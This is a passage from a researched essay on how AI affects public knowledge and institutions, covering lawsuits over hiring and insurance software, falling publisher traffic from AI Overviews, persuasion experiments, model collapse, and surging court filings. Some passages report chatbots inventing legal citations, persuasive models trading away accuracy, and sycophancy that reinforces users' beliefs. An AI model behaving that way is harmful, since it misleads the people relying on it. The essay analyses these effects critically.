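Derek Mobley, an American in his forties when he sued in 2023, says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through software from Workday. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday, which denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions, told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. The ruling settled only who could join the case, not whether the software treats older people unfairly. The suit matters because it targets the supplier, which, unlike any single employer, can see when many employers reject the same applicants.

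In another case, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for older people, and that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

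Since January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, has run its own pilot of AI-assisted review in six states. It pays technology companies a share of what they save on treatments judged unnecessary. A clinician must make any refusal, which is a real safeguard. But savings are still a proxy of the kind described earlier, because wrongful refusals that nobody contests also count as savings.

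### The bias of human decisions

People also make biased decisions, so a program's bias counts as a loss only if the program is worse than the people it replaces. In several studies, the program did better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an algorithm trained on New York City bail cases could cut crime by people awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more of them, or jail up to 42% fewer without an increase in crime, and could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

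Studies of hiring have found similar results. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made the final decision in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job a month later. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Raymond and Bergman tested programs for choosing whom to interview. A standard program picked better candidates than human recruiters did but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A program designed to also select candidates whose prospects were uncertain improved both quality and diversity.

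There are strong reasons not to treat human judgement as the safe default, but human bias differs from one employer to the next. Bone and colleagues cite an experiment on 108 companies, which found that discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between firms, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could hope for better from another. Human disagreement also produces evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their algorithm only because more lenient judges released defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed. If every court had followed one program, nobody would have known how those defendants would behave if released.

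Replacing a biased recruiter with a good program may improve one firm's decisions, but if every firm uses the same program, its remaining errors may become harder to escape and detect. The program in *Hiring as Exploration* suggests a partial remedy, which is to accept some uncertain cases on purpose and learn from them.

### Appeal rates and public registers

The most useful existing data are how often people appeal and how often they win, and the two rates need to be read together. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports that private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

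People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals that nobody contested may have been correct more often. Even if they were wrong only half as often as the contested ones, more than a million wrongful refusals would have gone uncorrected that year. A falling reversal rate could mean that decisions have improved, or that people with good cases have given up. To tell which, an agency would have to take a random sample of uncontested refusals each year, have staff decide them again without seeing the program's decision, and publish how often the two decisions differ.

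Public registers show where programs make or shape decisions, but only if organisations fill them in. The Guardian found in November 2024 that no British government department had registered an AI system since registration became compulsory for them earlier that year. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, yet when Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Researchers could repeat that count every year and record how many register entries name the supplier, since suppliers' names would reveal how many offices depend on the same model.

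## How public understanding erodes

Dutch parents got redress because journalists, lawyers and members of parliament found out what the tax authority was doing, and enough voters believed them. A society that can't find such things out, or can't agree on them afterward, will be slower to correct any harm from AI. AI could make public knowledge worse in several ways. People may stop visiting the websites that produce information, so that nobody pays for producing it. AI answers may contain errors. People may come to know a narrower range of things. Campaigns or companies may use AI to change what people believe.

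### Fewer visits to the source

People who search Google for a drug's side effects now often see an AI Overview, a few paragraphs of AI-written text above the links. If the overview answers their question, they have no reason to visit the websites it draws on. Those sites then earn no advertising revenue from these searches and lose a chance to gain regular readers.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured this effect in a randomised experiment. Early in 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks, and for some of them it hid AI Overviews. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times on average, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people who could not (39.8% less in a later summary by Agarwal and Sen). If these searches would otherwise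 have led to as many clicks on average as other searches, overviews removed about 16% of all clicks on ordinary results.

People who searched without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, which weakens the argument that overviews improve the service enough to justify the lost visits. However, all the participants used Chrome on a computer, and the results could differ on a phone.

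Data from ordinary browsing support this. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result on 8% of pages with an AI overview and 15% of pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview on only 1% of the pages that had one. The gap between pages with and without overviews remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search, although some questions need no click in any case.

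The effect on Wikipedia looks smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions before and after May 2024, when Google introduced overviews in the United States but not yet by default in Germany. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones, and a similar comparison with French articles gave 4.82%. The drop amounts to about 100 million visits a month. This estimate, from October 2026, replaces one of about 15% that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes. The effect on searches that showed an overview was presumably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The data end in December 2024, and overviews have spread since.

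News sites have lost far more search traffic. Google Search referrals fell 40.2% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from Chartbeat, which sells readership analytics to publishers, cited in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that search referrals fell 60% over two years for small publishers and 22% for large ones. Chatbots send very few readers to news sites.

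Total readership has fallen much less. Sites in Chartbeat's network had about 31.1 billion page views a month in the first seven months of 2026, down from about 32 billion in 2025, because loyal readers kept coming. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows a steeper drop in visits to top US news sites, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but its chart starts in the month of a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

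Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, told a US court in October 2026 that visitors to a sample of its members' sites fell 26% between 2023 and 2025, and that members' revenue fell 5% in 2025 (Press Gazette, *AI content retrieval 'already eating away' at publisher businesses, court told*). The trade body was supporting The New York Times in a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, so it had a reason to choose alarming figures. It also reported that total reading time fell 11%. Time per visitor therefore rose about 20%, which suggests that publishers lost mainly casual visitors.

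AI summaries can't explain the whole decline in news traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites were already losing direct visitors before Google introduced AI overviews. Search traffic held fairly steady during that period and began to fall only afterward.

Sites where people answer each other's questions may lose contributors as well as readers. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity there had fallen about 25% relative to comparable sites, including Russian and Chinese ones whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can find or correct the answer. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which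 discussion on Reddit grew after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the overviews often link to Reddit.

If the overview is right, the person who searched for side effects learns as much as she would have from the website. The danger is that losing visits causes the website to stop publishing, since AI can't summarise a council meeting that no reporter attended. There is strong evidence that visits fall, weaker evidence that revenue follows, and very little on how much reporting has disappeared as a result. In one case, Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55% in three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that media managers expect search referrals to fall by another 43% within three years. If they are right, small local sites are probably most at risk,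 because they depend heavily on search and have little power to negotiate payments from AI companies.

### Errors in the answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. The study built on an earlier BBC test. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, distinguished opinion from fact and gave enough context.

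AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, 31% had a serious sourcing problem and 20% had a major inaccuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 20% rate of major inaccuracies matters most for public knowledge, because an answer that credits the wrong newspaper can still be true. At that rate, someone who asked five questions a week would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer with a major inaccuracy each week (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming errors are independent.

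The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, which may have biased their judgments, but they published their criteria, and an invented quotation is an error no matter who finds it. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation. The test showed that the answers were often poor, but not whether people who relied on them were worse informed than if they had skimmed headlines or read a friend's posts. The assistants have also changed since 2025, and the EBU noted some improvement in just the months between the BBC's test and its own.

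Few people yet get most of their news from AI. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found that 10% of people in its international survey used chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. AI Overviews reach many more people, but Google turns them off for some breaking-news searches.

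### Why the range of knowledge could narrow

Even accurate answers could leave a society knowing less if everyone received the same ones. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this possibility. It represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people choose whether to learn by drawing from the whole curve at full price or from a discounted AI version that omits the tails. Public knowledge is the curve formed by recent draws.

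People in the model earn a reward for bringing public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from experience which method has earned them more. With no discount on AI, enough of them keep exploring the tails of the distribution, where less common knowledge lies. With a 20% discount, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than it does without one.

The 2.3 figure follows from settings that Peterson chose, so it is not a forecast. It also assumes that AI output leaves out rare knowledge and that people are slow to recognise the value of what they are missing. The first assumption is plausible for a question with a standard answer. A doctor who asks what causes tiredness will hear about anaemia long before a rare tropical infection. But if she asks the right question, a chatbot may describe the infection even when her own textbooks don't cover it. On the second assumption,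 Peterson stresses that people, unlike AI models, can choose to look for unusual sources if they think it worthwhile.

In autumn 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned readers who searched its website to see either ordinary results or the same results below an AI answer citing up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of these readers and reports that AI search made their collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common. This counts against the idea that AI summaries always push everyone toward the same few stories. But the AI could only cite articles from one newspaper, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a single summary replaces visits to many different sites.

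Model collapse is a similar narrowing in AI systems. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly trained a new language model on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

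Chance alone can produce the early losses. Suppose that 1% of documents mention a fact, and that a model trained on them writes 100 documents to train its successor. The probability that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, no later model can recover it. If the probability that a model mentions the fact in each document always equals the share of documents that mentioned it in its training data, the fact has a 99% chance of eventually vanishing and a 1% chance of eventually appearing in every document.

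Model collapse happens only if developers discard the original documents with each generation of models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if they keep the human data and add AI output to it. In a simple mathematical model, discarding the old data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

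Accumulation prevents models from getting steadily worse but may not let them improve. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

AI models are unlikely to collapse into nonsense, because developers can keep the human text they already have and filter what they add. But neither step can supply a missing account of events in 2035. If falling visits and revenue lead news sites to do less reporting, people and AI systems will both have less to learn from.

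### Persuasion by volume

Campaigns, companies and governments can also use AI to change minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. A November revision added a long-term follow-up.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and who could win up to £1,000.

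| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

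The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Fast, long messages can hold more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

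Such findings matter because accuracy and persuasiveness can conflict. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that trains a chatbot to change minds is optimising a measure that doesn't include accuracy. The conflict isn't inevitable, since some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

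The effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If a campaign could get 5% of voters into one such conversation with the AI, and the average effects carried over, opinion across the whole electorate would shift by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. Even these estimates may be too high, because the participants were paid and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

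A popular chatbot would not face the same limit. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a developer who tilted a chatbot's answers could repeat the influence at no extra cost. Nobody has measured how a year of such conversations affects people's opinions. The closest evidence is on sycophancy, which tends to strengthen users' existing beliefs rather than move everyone in one direction.

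The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A short conversation with a chatbot that addressed those reasons reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who examined 128 of the chatbot's claims rated 99.2% true and none false. This is strong evidence that facts can change minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the effect on public knowledge depends largely on who instructs the chatbot and what they tell it to do.

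### Denying real evidence

Once people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and many had taken their own pictures, but there would be no such evidence to confirm a secret recording of two people in a room.

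A sensible viewer should give video less weight as fakes become common. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and a 50% chance that a video would surface if she did. When fakes are rare, such a video might surface about an innocent minister 1% of the time, and seeing it should raise his estimate from 10% to 85%. If fakes become common enough that this happens 10% of the time, the same video should raise his estimate only to 36%. Even though the recording is genuine and the viewer has made no mistake, the public has lost most of its value as evidence.

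*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make realistic video from a sentence of text, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

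Deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) had little visible effect on the elections of 2024, though many had expected a wave of them. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that about half of the cases it examined from around the world involved no intent to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI. Fakes mainly reach people who already want to believe them, and those people had plenty of false material before AI. Still, video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, and even a fake that fools nobody can make later claims that real footage is fake more plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 still placed false information among the five most severe AI risks over the next five years.

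### Lower trust is not lower knowledge

Only 37% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted most news most of the time, according to the University of Oxford. This was the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, and trust fell in 29 of 48 markets. Somebody who stops believing a website that invents its stories is better informed than before, so falling trust does not prove that public knowledge is declining, although commentators often treat it as proof. Only 17% of people who don't use chatbots trust the news they provide, compared with 44% of users, and the non-users' caution may likewise be reasonable given the error rates the broadcasters found.

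Some people also seem to check sources more. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. Chatbot users who click through to a source are more likely than search users to say they want to verify what they read. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through. People probably overstate this habit. Chapekis and colleagues recorded actual behaviour and found that people clicked a cited source on just 1% of pages with an AI Overview. Overviews and chatbots are different products, but the gap is very large.

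Distrust does harm when it spreads to reliable sources. If a person sees 1,000 news stories, 950 of them true, and becomes ten percentage points less likely to believe any of them, she will reject about 95 more true stories and only 5 more false ones. Well-meant warnings can have this effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They made people less likely to believe false claims, but also true ones.

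### What to measure each year

The broadcasters' test would be much more useful if it were repeated every year. To make the results comparable, the broadcasters would have to keep the criteria fixed and have journalists regrade some old answers each year. They should also have the journalists grade ordinary search results and short news articles by the same criteria, without telling them where each text came from. That would show whether AI answers are more or less accurate than what they replace.

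Chartbeat publishes quarterly referral data that makes news traffic easy to follow. The breakdown by publisher size is more informative than the total, since total page views can stay flat while small sites disappear. The breakdown still probably understates the damage, because a site that closes is no longer a client and drops out of the data. Counts of working local reporters would capture those missing losses.

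Knowledge is harder to track than trust, because researchers need new facts to ask about each year. They can show people equal numbers of true and false statements about recent public events, then subtract the percentage of false statements people believe from the percentage of true ones. Suppose people believe 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, which gives a score of 40. If they believe 50% and 10% a few years later, they have become more distrustful, but the score is still 40 and they can tell true from false as well as before. If they instead believe 50% and 30%, the score falls to 20. A survey that measured only trust might show a similar decline in both cases.

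## How courts, universities and governments weaken

People who learn of a harm still need a court, regulator or parliament that can act on it. These institutions can lose that ability while keeping their staff and formal authority. AI can create more work than they can assess properly, or take over their judgement while officials continue to sign the decisions. Some scholars go further and argue that AI damages any institution that uses it.

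### Hartzog and Silbey's case

Hartzog and Silbey distinguish institutions from the organisations that embody them. Journalism, for example, is an institution with norms such as checking facts and publishing corrections, and a newspaper is an organisation that loses legitimacy if it ignores those norms. Institutions last because people inside and outside them believe in their purpose. They adapt because staff pass on what they know, argue about the rules and sometimes refuse to comply.

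Hartzog and Silbey argue that relying on AI for expertise harms an institution whether the system is right or wrong. When it is right, staff get less practice and newcomers learn less from experienced colleagues, and when it is wrong, the mistake spreads unless somebody finds and repairs it.

They also argue that AI "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments when someone would have stopped to think or object. In one of their examples, a taxpayer gets a bill for $100,000 and learns that the tax office doesn't know how its system arrived at the figure. Because nobody can explain the bill, she can't dispute the reasoning, and officials can't tell whether the rule behind it is a good one. An AI system also won't show the moral courage of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on.

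Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Someone who consults a chatbot instead of a colleague gets less practice in handling disagreement. Badly used AI can also damage working relationships. They cite a study in which 42% of people who had received sloppy AI-made work from a co-worker came to see that co-worker as less trustworthy.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 with *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*. His main objection, in the abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to compare it with courts and universities as they should work rather than as they do. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

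Hartzog and Silbey continued to defend the paper in interviews. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they hold that in most instances the damage comes from AI working exactly as intended. In the abstract of the June 2026 version, they still call current systems a death sentence. This would be a reply to someone who blamed misuse, but not to Perlman, because harm can be worth accepting.

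Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online journal Jotwell, finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He thinks the original paper's strength is that it treats institutions as social processes rather than as machines for producing degrees or verdicts. But he also thinks that some of the problems the paper blames on AI, such as impatience with hierarchy, began earlier for other reasons, and that AI is accelerating them.

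The dilemma about expertise is too broad, because it would count equally against legal databases, which also spared lawyers a skill and contained errors. Hartzog and Silbey themselves mention, in a footnote to an early draft, that universities responded to commercial databases by building free public ones, which looks like an institution adapting rather than dying. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but thought its critique fits current generative AI, not every possible kind.

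The argument about reasons holds up best against Perlman's question. A claimant can attack a clerk's bad reason and a higher court can reject it, but neither can happen if nobody has a reason, however poor the clerk's decisions used to be. A weaker version of the argument about expertise also holds up, since an office that stops training newcomers may eventually have nobody able to check its software. The claim that these losses must destroy institutions does not hold up, because the outcome depends on how people use AI and on what they had before.

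### When writing is cheap and judging is not

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving five times the usual number, which it attributed to AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a problem for courts. Drafting a lawsuit, a grant application or a research paper used to take so much effort that most people never started. AI removes much of that effort, but somebody still has to read what people submit.

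*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models the decision to sue without a lawyer. In a simplified version, suing is worthwhile if the chance of winning times the value of the claim exceeds the cost of drafting. If the chance is 10% and drafting takes effort worth $2,000, only claims above $20,000 are worth bringing. If AI cuts the effort to $500, the threshold falls to $5,000. Many of the new claims will be genuine ones that were previously too small to pursue.

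Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950. If filings rise 16%, to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 cases a month for as long as filings stay at that level. After a year the backlog is 1,200 cases and a new case waits about five weeks before a judge gets to it, which few people would notice. After five years the backlog is 6,000 and the wait is six months.

If a court that can decide 1,000 cases receives 1,100 and does nothing, everyone waits longer, which benefits parties such as a landlord withholding a tenant's deposit. The court could raise its fees until filings fall back to 1,000, but fees deter people who are short of money, whether or not they have a good case. It could limit how much one person can file, as the US National Institutes of Health did with research grants in 2025, when it capped applications at six per researcher per year after some had used AI to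 submit far more. Or the same judges could decide all 1,100 cases by spending 9% less time on each, or by letting software do part of the judging.

According to Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, courts have historically coped with surges in cases by shrinking people's rights. Arbel would prefer that courts use AI tools to handle more cases. Adding judges would avoid the choice between the two, but only Congress can create permanent federal judgeships.

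The example assumes that the extra cases take as long as the old ones. If each of the 150 extra cases took a third of the usual time, the total work would equal 1,000 ordinary cases and no backlog would form.

### What has happened in American courts

Not counting prisoners, the US federal courts received about 23,000 civil cases a year involving people without lawyers from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in fiscal year 2025. Shah and Levy report that the share of such cases rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8%, almost entirely because of plaintiffs without lawyers. The increase was concentrated in types of case where the main task is to tell a clear story, such as civil rights complaints. Patent cases and others that need long expert work hardly changed.

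Self-represented cases finished about as quickly as before the pandemic, but by mid-2025 they averaged 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose 158%. The new cases therefore do not seem to be the kind that courts can resolve quickly enough to avoid a backlog.

AI's contribution to the increase is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing, and that in 2025 federal agencies cut back on cases they used to bring for ordinary people. However, the self-represented share stayed flat at 11.4% until 2023 and only then rose sharply.

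Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in the same 89 districts. By 2025 self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The comparison rules out causes that affect both groups equally, such as a change in how a court records cases. It can't rule out household debt, such as overdue car loans, because that would affect only non-prisoners.

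The complaints themselves provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 of them through an AI detector, which flagged 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal text, but it wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints that predated capable chatbots. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, though nobody yet knows how much.

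More people can go to court without more of them getting justice. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than other complaints, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%) and they were no more likely to win. People who turn to AI may have weaker cases to begin with, so this doesn't show that AI made their cases worse. But it does suggest that judges can no longer take a complaint full of citations as a sign that somebody worked hard on it.

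AI as Normal Technology argues that when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce better and longer arguments, the case may cost neither of them less. According to Georgetown Law, companies suing over unpaid debts can file in bulk, and many of them win because the defendant never responds. Such cases mostly go to state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation and have much poorer data than federal courts.

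### Invented citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material. It had passed 700 entries worldwide by the end of 2025, most of them from that year. The count leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, so part of its growth may be due to judges starting to look for them.

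AI tools built for legal research reduce false answers but don't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and found that they gave false or misleadingly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. A clerk may need several minutes to establish that a case doesn't exist, even though a chatbot can invent one in a second.

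### Conferences, exams and consultations

Universities rely on peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020, and reviewers have begun to use AI to help. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) searched the reviews for four conferences for words that chatbots overuse, such as "commendable". They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

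Two years later the figures were higher. *Nature* reported that Pangram, the company whose detector Shah and Levy used, classed 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-written, but only about 1% of the papers. GPTZero, which also sells a detector, reported in January 2026 that it had found invented references in about 50 of more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS. Several reviewers had read each of those papers. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it shows that nobody checked that reference.

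Exam answers are also easier to write than to judge. Scarfe and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted AI-written answers for 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. Markers failed to flag 94% of them and on average gave them better grades than real students' answers. These were unsupervised take-home exams, so the university could solve much of the problem by putting students back in an exam hall, though this would cost some money and limit what it can test.

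Governments had trouble with fake public comments before chatbots existed. When the US communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Many repeated the same phrases, which made them easier to find. Max Weiss, then also a student, avoided this repetition by using an early language model to write 1,001 varied comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho. He submitted them, making up more than half of all comments received, and then withdrew them. People did no better than chance at telling them from human comments, according to his paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019).

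American agencies must respond to significant points in public comments on proposed rules, but they don't officially count the comments as votes. A million copies of one letter therefore need only one answer. A thousand different AI-written arguments could take much longer to answer, even if one company sent them all.

### When officials only sign

The easiest way for an office to deal with an overwhelming workload is to have software draft its decisions. If staff then approve the drafts without examining them, an official's name still appears on each letter, but nobody has exercised the judgement that the signature is supposed to represent.

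Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described an extreme case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at the US health insurer Cigna picked out claims that didn't match a list of approved treatments, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account.

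In Poland, a program introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). A very accurate program would need few corrections, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that the clerks were careless. But if the program was wrong about even 5% of people, the clerks corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes.

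In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Other reviewers have done better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a fault. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had talked to the person reporting the concern and could look up the family's records. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found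 that Dutch civil servants gave no more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a human expert.

Human review therefore seems to work when reviewers have information of their own, enough time and the freedom to disagree. Laws often require review without providing any of these. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. A nominal reviewer may be worse than none, because the reviewer's approval makes a system look safer than it is and gives the public an official to blame.

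### Where AI has helped

Lawyers did not file fewer federal cases as self-representation grew, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued without AI. That counts as wider access to the courts even if few of them win. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that victories remain very rare. Georgetown Law interprets the same data more hopefully, finding that self-represented people lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more often than they did before ChatGPT.

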